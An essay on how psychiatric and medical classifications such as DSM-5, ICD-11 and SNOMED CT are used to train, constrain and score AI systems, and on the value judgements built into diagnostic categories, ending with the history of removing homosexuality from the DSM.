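# Value judgements in the classifications that ground AI outputs, with psychiatric diagnosis as the test case

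## How classifications ground AI outputs

A classification divides a domain into named categories so that different people can record the same thing in the same way. Medicine has several large classifications, and many AI systems depend on them. Developers train models on the categories, let models look up codes in the classifications, and score models by whether their answers match. Grounding means tying a model's outputs to an outside source like this, and the manual, ontology or code list used as the source is the system's reference classification.

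Some of the categories rest on judgements about what is harmful or worth treating, but readers of a model's answer usually see only the category. Psychiatry shows the problem most plainly because psychiatrists have few laboratory tests or scans to go on. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *WiseMind* that telling one mental disorder from another depends almost entirely on what patients say about themselves. Psychiatrists therefore rely on the wording of the diagnostic manual to decide much of what a blood test might settle in another specialty.

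### Code lists, taxonomies and ontologies

A code list is a set of identifiers with labels. F32.2, for instance, stands for a single episode of severe major depression without psychotic features. A bare list gives a computer no information about how F32.2 relates to any other code.

A taxonomy also orders its categories by subsumption, the "is a kind of" relation. For example, bacterial pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, and pneumonia is a kind of infectious lung disease, so whatever is true of all infectious lung diseases is true of bacterial pneumonia.

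An ontology, in the information-science sense, is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, written so that a computer can draw inferences from it. The usual teaching example is an ontology of pizza. *Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, 2025) counts 100 classes in it (pizzas, toppings, bases, countries), 8 properties that link them, such as having a topping, and 800 axioms, which are logical statements. Some axioms make two classes disjoint, so that nothing can be both a pizza and a topping. Others define a class by a condition, such as defining a cheesy pizza as any pizza with a cheese topping. A program called a reasoner can then infer from its toppings that a Margherita is a cheesy pizza, without anyone having to label it as one.

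### DSM, ICD and SNOMED CT

Three classifications matter most for psychiatric AI, and they do quite different jobs.

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) contains criteria for psychiatric diagnoses. A typical entry lists symptoms, how many must be present and for how long, and the circumstances that rule the diagnosis out. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the American Psychiatric Association describes the manual as a common language for clinicians and researchers, and notes that it contains no treatment guidelines. The association also explains that the codes beside each disorder, often mistaken for DSM codes, come from the ICD.

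The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) covers all of medicine. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes it largely so that countries can count deaths and illnesses in comparable ways, which explains its structure. The WHO follows an international standard that defines a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories" for a specific purpose. Every case must therefore fit exactly one category, so the ICD includes "other specified" and "unspecified" classes for cases that fit nowhere else.

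ICD-11, the current revision, has two layers. An entity can have several parents in the underlying database, called the Foundation. For example, tuberculous meningitis is both an infection and a brain disease. The WHO draws lists for statistical use from the Foundation, and each entity in them has exactly one parent. The WHO also publishes a book of diagnostic requirements for mental disorders, which has roughly the same role in ICD-11 as the DSM's criteria have in American psychiatry. Hospitals and insurers in the United States still use ICD-10-CM, a national version of the previous revision.

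SNOMED CT is a terminology for writing health records, and the most ontology-like of the three. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide*, it consists of concepts, human-readable descriptions of them, and relationships between them. Viral pneumonia, for example, has an "is a" link to pneumonia, a "causative agent" link to virus and a "finding site" link to lung tissue. A concept can have many parents. Some concepts are "defined", meaning that their links are enough to distinguish them from other concepts. An acute disease is any disease with a sudden onset or a short duration, so software can classify conditions under that heading automatically. Other concepts, including "disease", are "primitive", meaning that their links are not enough to do this. The one defining link for "disease" makes it a kind of clinical finding, and "drug action" has the same link. Software can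 therefore find the conditions classified under "disease", but the formal definitions don't state what a disease is.

All three systems can be used in one patient's file. A psychiatrist may make the diagnosis using DSM criteria and record it as a SNOMED CT concept, which software may then map to an ICD code for billing.

### Five ways to constrain a model

A classification can enter an AI system as training labels, as retrieved text, as a graph or set of rules, as a fixed list of permitted answers, or as the answer key of a test. Many systems use more than one of these.

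To train a model with labels, a developer collects cases, assigns each a category, and adjusts the model until its predictions match the categories. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, did this for a system that predicts diagnoses from hospital progress notes. One of their datasets, 4,815 notes from the University of Wisconsin health system, had no human annotation, so the researchers used a program to extract SNOMED CT concepts from the notes. They kept the concepts of the type "disease or syndrome" and treated them as the correct answers in both training and evaluation. Such labels take little work to produce, but the model gets no credit for identifying a condition that is missing from SNOMED CT or classified there under another type.

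Retrieval doesn't change the model's training. Instead, software finds the relevant entry and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Babaei Giglou and colleagues tried a very simple form of this, pasting the pizza ontology into the prompts of several language models before asking them questions about pizza. They treat the ontology as the "primary source of truth", though they concede that the model may sometimes be more accurate than the ontology on such a familiar subject.

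In January 2026, Anthropic released a connector that lets its model Claude look up ICD-10 diagnosis and procedure codes for medical coding, billing and claims management. The data come from two US federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Looking codes up is safer than recalling them because the list keeps changing. The American edition in force from October 2026 adds 190 codes and deletes 30, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026).

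A knowledge graph or rule set also steers the AI's reasoning. In WiseMind, the psychiatric interviewing system that Wu and colleagues built, the DSM-5 decision paths form a graph. After each reply from the patient, one language-model agent consults the graph and chooses one of four conclusions: the criterion is met, it is not met, more detail is needed, or the patient has contradicted an earlier answer. That choice determines the next step in the graph, and a second agent words the next question kindly.

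Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, keep the language model out of the diagnosis altogether. Their model reads the ICD-11 requirements for four mood disorders and translates them into Datalog, a programming language for logical rules. An expert then checks and corrects the program, and an ordinary rule engine applies it to patients. The rules have this general form:

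*core symptoms ≥ 1, and core + qualifying symptoms ≥ 2, and relevant past episodes ≥ 1 → diagnosis*

with the actual numbers and durations taken from the manual. The correcting matters. The best draft, by OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 22 of 30 hypothetical patients right. It had taken the manual's phrase "history of" so literally that its final rules ignored current symptoms. After the expert had added 57 lines and removed 10, the program got all 30.

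Sometimes the developer lists the permitted answers, the software rejects or never offers any others, and the model picks the closest. SNOMED CT supports this with "value sets", which limit what may go into a given field of a record or message. Kim and Wang's list had four mood disorders and the option of no diagnosis, and their Patient 20 shows how much such a list can affect the result. This patient has had delusions, disorganised behaviour and passivity experiences (the sense that some outside force controls one's thoughts or actions) for about four weeks, with one depressive episode in the past. These symptoms appear in the ICD-11 description of schizophrenia, but schizophrenia was not on the list. The test's correct answer was "single episode depressive disorder", apparently because of the past episode. The three 2024 language models that Kim and Wang asked directly all gave no diagnosis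 and were marked wrong.

Patient 20 also shows a classification used as an answer key. The test's designers write cases, record the diagnosis that the manual assigns to each, and count how often the system agrees. Wu and colleagues took 64 diagnoses from their DSM-5 graph and generated three simulated patients for each, 192 in all. WiseMind's first-choice diagnosis agreed with DSM-5 in 85.6% of cases, across 1,206 simulated conversations and 180 sessions in which human volunteers retold the simulated patients' stories in their own words. Kim and Wang's 30 out of 30 likewise measures agreement with ICD-11. Both scores are good evidence that a system can follow its manual, but a mistake in the manual would not lower either score.

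### From a sentence to an insurance claim

Suppose a woman in the United States tells an intake assistant that works from DSM-5 criteria, "I used to live for my garden, and since about Easter I can't make myself go out there."

The assistant has to match her remark to a symptom. DSM-5 lists nine for a depressive episode, which *Introducing a depression-like syndrome for translational neuropsychiatry* sets alongside those of ICD-11, and the assistant chooses "diminished interest or pleasure in activities". It has to interpret what she said, since she might have meant that she was tired or that her knee hurt, but the nine options came from the classification. If she had said that she was lonely, that remark alone would not have counted towards any of them.

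Over the next few minutes she also describes low mood, broken sleep, exhaustion, weight loss, a feeling of worthlessness and trouble concentrating, all lasting well over two weeks. The model counts seven symptoms in total and applies the threshold from DSM-5, which requires at least five symptoms for at least two weeks, including either low mood or loss of interest.

The exact threshold makes no difference for her, but it would for a man with low mood, loss of interest, broken sleep, exhaustion and hopelessness. ICD-11 requires five symptoms out of ten, as Mario Maj explains in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, and hopelessness is one of the ten, so he meets the count. DSM-5 has no separate entry for hopelessness, so he has only four symptoms and falls short. Four symptoms were enough under ICD-10, according to *Affective disorders*. The same model could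 therefore give him different results for the same answers, depending on which manual the developer had loaded.

After counting the symptoms, the assistant checks that they impair the woman's life and applies the classification's exclusions, which require that no drug, other illness or past mania explains them better. She has never had an earlier episode, so the diagnosis is major depressive disorder, single episode. The manual's severity grades depend on the number of symptoms, their intensity and how far they disable her. The assistant has some room for judgement in choosing a grade, and it proposes "severe" because she has stopped working and can barely get through the day.

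The next step is assigning the code, where the model has no discretion. A single severe episode of major depression without psychotic features is coded F32.2, which a connector like Anthropic's can look up. HIPAA, the federal health-insurance law, requires coders to follow the official guidelines published by the CDC (2026), but the classification's own conventions take precedence where the two conflict.

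Her psychiatrist has confirmed the diagnosis, recommends transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain, and sends a claim to the insurer. The diagnosis code on the form is meant to show the payer that the treatment is for a covered condition and is medically necessary, according to advice that AAPC, a trade body for medical coders, gave before the United States switched to ICD-10. AAPC's examples for this treatment were the codes for severe depression, so if her depression had been graded "moderate" two steps earlier, she might have been denied the treatment, depending on the policy. Under an older Medicare rule, CMS returns a claim without a valid diagnosis code as incomplete.

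The insurer may also use a model. Anthropic offers Claude for reviewing prior authorisation requests, in which it compares the patient's records with the coverage requirements and proposes a determination for the payer's staff. Whether the insurer pays depends on its policy, but the policy identifies her in the classification's terms, by the code F32.2 rather than by anything about her garden.

### Why developers ground outputs

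Developers accept these constraints because language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and an invented billing code looks much like a real one. A code taken from the official list at least exists. Babaei Giglou and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report fewer fabrications when their models worked from a formal source.

Grounded answers are also easier to check. If Kim and Wang's program does not give someone a diagnosis, a clinician can read the rules and find which condition the person did not meet, whereas a language model's direct answer is opaque even when it is correct. Their design also improves privacy, because the language model needs only the manual and the patient's details go to the rule engine.

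Classifications also support interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange information without losing its meaning. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, uses SNOMED CT to share records with the federal health systems for veterans and the military. Because SNOMED CT is a hierarchy, a safety alert written for "stroke" also covers thrombotic stroke, without anyone having to list the subtypes. The WHO, on its page *Classifications and terminologies*, now presents its classifications as a foundation for clinical AI and names AI developers among their users, alongside doctors, governments and insurers. An assistant that used no classification might write a perceptive paragraph about the woman and her garden, but her psychiatrist would still need a code before anyone would pay for the treatment.

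## What makes a category value-laden

A category is value-laden when defining it, setting its boundary or deciding whether to include it in a classification requires a judgement about what is good, bad, harmful or worth treating. The woman who gave up her garden, for example, received the code F32.2 partly because her psychiatrist judged that something bad had happened to her and that medicine should treat it.

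A category is value-laden only if it depends on moral, social or political values. Wang's *Values, Disagreement, and Psychiatric Classification* distinguishes these from epistemic values, such as predictive accuracy and consistency, which help researchers find out what is true. A committee that prefers the more accurate of two definitions relies on an epistemic value, and that alone does not make the category value-laden.

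A diagnostic category is value-laden if two psychiatrists can agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about whether she has the disorder, because only one of them thinks her condition is harmful enough to treat. The facts they agree on include how she will fare with and without treatment.

### Bias, wording, convention and social effects

Biased data are a different problem from value-laden categories. Suppose the clinics in one city rarely diagnose depression in men, because men there seldom mention low mood. A model that learns from those records will miss depressed men. Better records would fix this, but no number of records could determine how much low mood a man should have to endure before a doctor treats it.

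Whether a category's name is offensive is also a separate question from whether the category is value-laden. Psychiatrists replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability", and choosing a name can be a decision about stigma. But a new name doesn't move anyone into or out of the category, and a category with a polite name can have a highly contestable boundary.

Some categories depend on human attitudes without involving approval or disapproval. Roberts and Wilkinson, in *Status and Constitution in Psychiatric Classification*, give the example of the queen in chess. A bottle top can be the queen if the players agree that it is, whether or not they like it. Units of measurement are also conventions, and people could have chosen a heavier kilogram without changing their opinion of the things they weigh. "Vermin" and "litter" do involve disapproval. An animal, for example, is vermin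 only if people regard it as a nuisance.

A neutral category can have large social effects. Blood groups determine who can safely give blood to whom, and a patient with a rare group may wait longer for a transfusion. The wait may be unfair, but a laboratory test still settles which group the patient has.

### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Psychiatric criteria contain many words that describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words "thick", a label that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with "thin" concepts such as good and wrong, which have little descriptive content. Calling an act selfish normally criticises it, but also describes it, since a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others to some degree. Similarly, a clinician who uses the phrase "excessive guilt",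 one of the symptoms of depression in DSM-5, describes a strong feeling and also judges that it is more than the patient ought to feel.

The philosopher John McDowell argued that a word's description can't always be separated from its evaluation. Someone with no grasp of a community's sexual morality, for example, could not reliably predict what its members would call lewd. Other philosophers think such words are evaluative only in how people use them, not in what they mean. On either view, a committee revising a diagnostic manual would still have to make value judgements. It could replace "impaired at work" with "absent for ten days in a month", which a computer can check, but it would have to decide that absence is the right thing to count and that ten days is enough.

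Thick concepts also appear in scientific findings. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement about the nature of that variable. (Prudential judgements concern what is good for the person in question.) One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can test it with surveys and stress hormone measurements, but only after someone has decided what well-being is. "Insomnia raises the risk of depression" is also mixed if a person counts as depressed only when the symptoms impair their life.

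The choice of definition can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether money makes people better off therefore depends on which of the two a researcher counts as well-being.

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed keeping such judgements out of science by having researchers make only conditional claims, such as "if depression is defined like this, insomnia raises the risk of it", without endorsing the definition. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which definitions to study, because there are far too many to study them all. Leaving the choice to philosophers or the public would not work well, because similar choices come up throughout a study and because scientists' knowledge of the facts improves their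 judgement about values. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what happened to orphans in institutions.

She does see two dangers in mixed claims. One is imposition, when researchers adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She recommends that researchers state the judgement openly and check whether the finding holds under rival definitions. If it doesn't, the people affected should deliberate with the experts about which definition to use. Nagel's conditional form helps with the first step, even if it can't make a science value-free, because a reader who sees "depressed, as DSM-5 defines it" knows that there is a definition to question.

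### The argument from definitions

Wang describes two arguments for the view that psychiatric classification is value-laden. The first, which Wang takes from Fulford, Thornton and Graham, starts from the criteria themselves. Applied to schizophrenia, it runs as follows:

1. The DSM criteria require that work, relationships or self-care have fallen "markedly below" their earlier level for much of the time since the illness began.
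2. To decide whether someone meets this requirement, a clinician needs norms for work and social life, and a view of how much harm makes a decline "marked".
3. Judgements about such norms and harms are value judgements.
4. Therefore nobody can diagnose schizophrenia by these criteria without making value judgements.

The second premise is the most open to attack. Measuring a decline raises the same problem as the ten days of absence, since someone must choose what to count and how much of it. This is a difficulty for a critic who says that a decline is a plain fact, like a fall in temperature, that a clinician can measure by counting lost working days or friends.

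The argument also has to be made category by category, because neither DSM-5 nor the WHO makes harm a strict requirement for every disorder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), DSM-5 describes mental disorders as "usually" associated with significant distress or disability, and the WHO's wording is "in most cases". The argument is strongest where the criteria explicitly mention impairment or distress.

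### Can disease be value-free?

The philosopher Christopher Boorse argues that harm has no place in the definition of disease. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) begins with a reference class, an age group of one sex of a species. The normal function of an organ is whatever it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is thus to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. Boorse adds a clause for damage that the environment does to nearly everyone. Biologists can in principle establish all this by observation and statistics.

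Boorse has good examples against the idea that a disease is just a condition people dislike. Being short can spoil someone's life more than a mild allergy does, yet only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease, even though catching it would be lucky during a smallpox epidemic. He also separates disease from treatment, since doctors perform cosmetic surgery on healthy people and recognise diseases they can't treat.

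The most serious objection, from Kingma's *What is it to be healthy?* (2007), is that the theory's results depend on which reference classes are used. Among very heavy drinkers a damaged liver is statistically normal, so if heavy drinkers were a permitted class, their livers would count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude this class on the ground that its members are ill, because that would use the idea of disease to define disease. He can't appeal to nature either, because although Kingma is both a woman and short-sighted, she finds no further fact that makes "women" a proper reference class and "short-sighted people" an improper one. If sexual orientation were added to the list of reference classes, the theory would classify homosexuality as normal function instead of disease.

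Kingma takes a reply from Boorse's later work. Building a house of wood rather than concrete is an evaluative choice, but it doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. Likewise, medicine may have chosen to focus on one set of comparisons, but the results can still be plain facts. Kingma accepts the point about concepts, but answers that anyone who asks whether a disputed condition is a disease wants to know which comparison to make, and Boorse's theory presupposes an answer to that question.

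*Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse, arguing that the charge of circularity makes excessive demands on method and that a naturalist can resist the claim that personal or cultural values separate health from pathology. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) supports Kingma with a clinical case, the diagnosis of low bone density in children, in which physicians adjust the comparison group using what they already know about health and disease. Kingma has the stronger argument for contested diagnoses, where people most want a value-free answer. The dispute makes no difference to the diagnosis of a broken leg, because every plausible reference class gives the same result.

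Jerome Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" account is a compromise between value-based and factual definitions of mental disorder. On this account, a condition is a disorder if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from the failure of an internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning the effect that explains why the mechanism evolved. The harm criterion is openly evaluative, while the dysfunction criterion is supposed to be factual. The dysfunction criterion stops a society from declaring its dissidents ill, because someone imprisoned for their opinions has been harmed but need not have a failed internal mechanism.

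Boorse objects to the harm condition because medicine recognises harmless diseases. Wakefield's defenders can answer that a harmless fault in one part of the body need not be a disorder of the whole person. Boorse (2024) replies that medicine does not draw such distinctions and that every diagnosis is of the individual, citing emphysema, type 1 diabetes and coronary atherosclerosis. He seems right about general medicine, where a doctor will record diseased arteries in a patient who feels well. Psychiatrists have less reason to follow him, since they usually learn of a mental disorder through the trouble it causes.

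The dysfunction condition is hard to apply because scientists know little about what most mental mechanisms evolved to do. A mechanism may also work as it evolved to and still cause misery in a modern city. Wakefield's defenders can say that a person in this position needs help but has no disorder. That answer is consistent, but a psychiatrist would need to know the evolutionary history of the patient's symptoms to apply it.

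Normativists go further and hold that values partly determine what counts as dysfunction. *Defining mental illnesses* (Sisti, Young and Caplan, 2013) applies this view even to the Research Domain Criteria, a framework that the US National Institute of Mental Health designed around genes, brain circuits and behaviour. Researchers can measure differences between brains, but someone must decide which differences are pathological. The paper adds that every classification reflects human interests, including the line between a tropical storm and a hurricane. The storm is a weaker example than the brain. People choose the threshold wind speed for practical reasons, but an instrument can then classify each storm, and calling one a hurricane need not mean judging it to be bad.

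Boorse's example of the short person is the obvious difficulty for normativists. If disvalue were enough to make something a disease, shortness would be one, and so would any behaviour that a society happened to dislike. Normativists can reply that disvalue is necessary but not sufficient. Roberts and Wilkinson distinguish what gives something its status from what it is made of. A crisp packet on a path is litter because of our values, though its being plastic is a matter of chemistry. Similarly, values would make a state of mind a disorder, and neuroscientists might then discover what it consists of.

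Sisti, Young and Caplan also deny that values make diagnosis arbitrary. Feminist critics have shown that ideas about proper female behaviour shaped the diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, but clinicians reliably observe the behaviour it describes, and most people would agree that this behaviour causes suffering. The three writers base the objectivity of DSM-5 on wide agreement about values such as dignity and self-determination. This works well for severe depression but less well for a disputed diagnosis, because people who all value dignity may still disagree about whether the diagnosis protects it.

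The dispute matters less for diagnostic manuals than for the theory of disease. As Roberts and Wilkinson note, all sides accept that a society makes value judgements when it decides who should get limited medical resources. Boorse himself says that calling something a disease doesn't settle whether to treat it. A manual that insurers and clinics use to make that decision needs value judgements even if his theory is correct.

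### The argument from consequences

Wang's second argument doesn't depend on what disorder means:

1. Adding, splitting, renaming or removing a category, or moving its threshold, affects people's lives.
2. The scientific evidence often leaves more than one option open.
3. Whoever chooses among the open options should weigh their effects on people, and weighing harms against benefits requires value judgements.
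4. Therefore values should play a part in these decisions.

Blood groups affect people's lives, but under the second premise they are not value-laden because the chemistry fully determines the classification. The premise also limits the argument, which does not justify overruling good evidence just because the result is unwelcome.

If scientists tried to keep values out of a classification by publishing only a scale of severity, others would have to make the value judgement about where treatment should begin. A DSM-5 work group proposed dropping the thresholds for personality disorders. Clinicians found the new scales confusing and worried about insurance payments, and in 2012 the American Psychiatric Association's assembly, made up mostly of clinicians, voted to put the scales in an appendix. Had the proposal succeeded, hospitals and insurers would have had to set their own thresholds. DSM-5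 was also the first edition for which anyone proposing a new category had to consider whether it would do more harm than good.

### Inductive risk: a threshold from two costs

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on uncertain evidence. Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas has argued more recently, that the seriousness of the possible errors should affect how much evidence people demand. For instance, fairly weak evidence that a drug causes heart attacks may be enough to act on.

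Simple arithmetic shows how this works for a diagnosis. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disorder, C1 the cost of a false diagnosis and C2 the cost of a missed one, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. A diagnosis will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. Withholding the diagnosis has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Diagnosing is therefore the better choice when (1 − *p*) × C1 is less than *p* × C2, which rearranges to:

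*p > C1 / (C1 + C2)*

If a missed case and a false diagnosis are equally bad, the threshold for diagnosis is 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if a missed case is four times as bad as a false diagnosis, and rises to 0.8 if the reverse is true.

If 100 patients each have a 30% chance of having the disorder, diagnosing them all produces about 70 false diagnoses, and diagnosing none of them misses about 30 cases. Counting each error as one unit of harm gives totals of 70 and 30, so it is better to diagnose nobody. Counting each missed case as four units instead, with the same patients and evidence, gives totals of 70 and 120, so it is better to diagnose everyone.

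Research can help estimate the harms of overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis. Wang lists stigma, needless exposure to drugs and the diversion of scarce care among the harms of overdiagnosis, and untreated distress and poorer health and work among those of underdiagnosis. But no study can show how many months of untreated distress are as bad as an undeserved stigma. The harms also vary between people. Roberts and Wilkinson observe that moderately low mood may do more damage to someone caring for a relative or about to sit exams. A developer who leaves a diagnostic model at the common default threshold of 0.5 has in effect treated the two errors as equally bad for everyone, perhaps without thinking about it.

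Similar reasoning applies when a committee decides how many symptoms a diagnosis should require. Suppose that 30% of people with four symptoms of depression need treatment, and 55% of those with five. If missing someone who needs treatment is as bad as diagnosing someone who doesn't, the diagnosis should require five symptoms. If it is four times as bad, the diagnosis should require only four. The man in the earlier example, who had only four of the DSM-5 symptoms, would then receive a diagnosis.

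Better tests would reduce inductive risk, but they would not make the category value-free. Alexandrova argues more generally that mixed claims would remain value-laden even if moral considerations had no influence on standards of evidence. A perfect brain scan could put every patient's probability of having the disorder at 0 or 1. The harms of false positives and false negatives would then no longer matter, because there would be no errors, but somebody would still have had to decide which brain states the scan should look for.

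### What experts disagree about

Wang finds that experts disagreed about more than values in the dispute over gaming disorder, which the WHO included in ICD-11 in 2018. Critics warned of moral panic, stigma for healthy players and forced treatment of children. Supporters, many of them clinicians, replied that people were already seeking treatment, that health systems often won't pay without a recognised diagnosis, and that requiring significant impairment would limit false positives.

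Both sides seem to have agreed that stigma is bad and that it is good to treat people who need treatment. They disagreed about what effects the new category would have, and neither produced much evidence. Wang concludes that much of the dispute was factual, and that psychiatrists could make progress on it by working with social scientists to study the effects of a diagnosis.

But part of the dispute did concern values. Supporters argued that the ICD exists mainly for patients and clinicians, so their needs should come first. Critics saw no reason why those needs should always outweigh the interests of the many healthy people who play games. Better predictions would not settle that disagreement. Wang sees a similar conflict in the vote on personality disorders, where clinicians wanted easy-to-use categories and researchers wanted scales that would help them make discoveries.

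Wang proposes handling such conflicts through classificatory pluralism, the use of different classifications for different purposes. Neuroscientists already use the Research Domain Criteria, which have not replaced the DSM in clinics. One objection is that psychiatry would lose its common language, and Wang answers that experts can map one system onto another, as biologists do with rival taxonomies. Another is that people would simply argue about which system to use. Wang replies that at least some disputes would end, because a research system would no longer have to suit insurers. That is plausible for the personality scales. Pluralism would help less with gaming disorder, where the two sides disagreed about whether a single official list should include it.

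### Four places where values enter

Values most visibly affect which conditions a classification includes. ICD-11 lists gaming disorder as a diagnosis, but the DSM-5 work group placed internet gaming disorder among the conditions for further study. The group had found more evidence of significant harm than for other proposed behavioural addictions, but not enough to confirm a mental disorder. Deciding how much evidence of harm is enough involves inductive risk, because the threshold depends on how serious it would be to include a condition wrongly or to leave it out wrongly. Values can also affect which symptoms a committee includes in a category, such as whether it counts hopelessness towards depression.

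The threshold may be explicit, such as a number of symptoms or a duration. If it is a word such as "significant" or "markedly", each clinician or model has to set the threshold for every patient.

Exclusions keep some people out of a category even though they resemble the people in it. Before DSM-5, for example, the rules for depression excluded recently bereaved people. Exclusion can matter a great deal to those affected. When the DSM-5 committee merged Asperger's syndrome and several related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder, studies predicted that many people with an existing diagnosis would no longer qualify, and some stood to lose expensive support such as one-to-one therapy. After autism groups protested, the committee added a proviso that people with an established diagnosis would receive the new one.

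The purpose of a category affects all these choices. A researcher testing a drug may want a high threshold, so that nearly everyone in the trial has the condition, while a screening service may want a low one, so that it misses few people who have it. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre argued in 2013 that no single version of the DSM could suit every use, because different uses call for different thresholds, and that clinical work should take priority. If it does, an insurer whose model applies DSM criteria to decide which treatments to pay for will be using thresholds set for clinical work.

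## Disputed psychiatric diagnoses as test cases

Psychiatrists have changed several official categories while still disagreeing about them. In the disputes over homosexuality, gender identity and grief, we can separate the facts both sides accepted, the facts they argued about, and the value judgement that remained. General paresis, a fatal form of insanity that turned out to be late syphilis, is a useful comparison because a discovery largely settled how to classify it.

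### Homosexuality

The first edition of the DSM (1952) classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) called it a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces the idea to Richard von Krafft-Ebing, a German psychiatrist who in 1886 described all non-procreative sex, including masturbation, as psychopathology. Freud thought homosexuality was a kind of arrested development, not an illness, but after his death in 1939 most psychoanalysts followed Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex, caused by inadequate parenting.

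The analysts drew their conclusions mainly from patients, many of whom had sought treatment because they were unhappy. Researchers who studied other people got different results. Alfred Kinsey's surveys in the 1940s suggested that homosexual activity was far more common than psychiatrists had supposed, though later surveys produced much lower figures. But a condition can be common and still be a disorder, as tooth decay is. In a more relevant study in 1957, Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients. Experts who assessed the results without knowing which men were gay found no difference between the groups, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019). Her sample was small, but a few dozen healthy gay men are enough to refute the belief, held by many psychiatrists at the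 time, that all gay men were severely disturbed.

Psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. At the 1972 meeting, the psychiatrist John Fryer, wearing a rubber mask and introduced as Dr. H. Anonymous, told his colleagues that he was gay. He had been forced out of a training post when his superiors found out.

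In a paper included in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's task force on nomenclature, argued for removing the diagnosis of homosexuality. He wrote that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes subjective distress or regularly goes with some general impairment in social functioning. Homosexuality by itself did not qualify, he argued, because many homosexual people were content with their orientation and functioned well.

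An opponent could reply that failure to function heterosexually is itself an impairment. Spitzer answered that psychiatrists would then have to classify any failure to function in the way society or the profession thinks best as a disorder. The manual would then need entries for celibacy, vegetarianism, religious fanaticism, racism and male chauvinism.

The case for removing homosexuality from DSM-II rested mainly on Spitzer's new definition of a disorder. He had reached it by looking for what the other disorders in the manual had in common. Homosexuality was the main exception, so an opponent could fairly complain that he had found his rule by setting aside the disputed case. Still, if one entry fails a test that nearly all the others pass, somebody ought to explain why it is on the list, and the explanation offered was that heterosexuality is better.

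Spitzer also listed claims that he thought hardly anyone on either side of the dispute could deny, including that many homosexual people were satisfied and well, while many others were troubled by their orientation or wished to change it. He also included the claim that modern treatment enabled a significant proportion of those who wished to change to do so, but there was very little evidence for this. Drescher's earlier review, *Queer Diagnoses* (2009), describes a study in which Irving Bieber and his colleagues treated 106 homosexual men with psychoanalysis and claimed to have cured 27% of them. When critics challenged them a decade later to produce a cured patient, they could not.

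The facts in dispute were mostly about causes. Some psychiatrists thought that unhappy homosexual patients suffered from the inner conflicts that had made them homosexual, and others blamed the hostility around them. Charles Socarides, a New York psychiatrist who opposed removing the diagnosis, appealed to evolution, and TIME's *The Sexes* quoted him as saying that male and female are "programmed to mate with the opposite sex". Research could in principle show what evolution favoured and where the distress came from, but not that a contented person with no wish for a partner of the other sex has something wrong with them. Judd Marmor, a psychoanalyst who supported removing the diagnosis, called it a moral judgement. Spitzer himself argued in his 1981 paper *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* that the issue was a value judgement about heterosexuality, not a factual dispute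 about homosexuality.

The association's board voted for the change in December 1973, with 13 members in favour, two abstaining and four absent. Opponents petitioned for a vote of the whole membership, which took place in 1974. The APA Foundation's *APA official ballot for amendments referendum* records 5,854 votes for the board's decision, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. The usual figure of 58% support includes abstentions in the total; without them, support was 61%. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, gave the number of eligible voters as 17,910, so turnout was about 56%. Socarides later put it at 25%. The eight psychiatrists in Kihss's headline complained, with more justification, that a gay rights organisation had conceived and paid for a campaign letter signed by the association's leaders.

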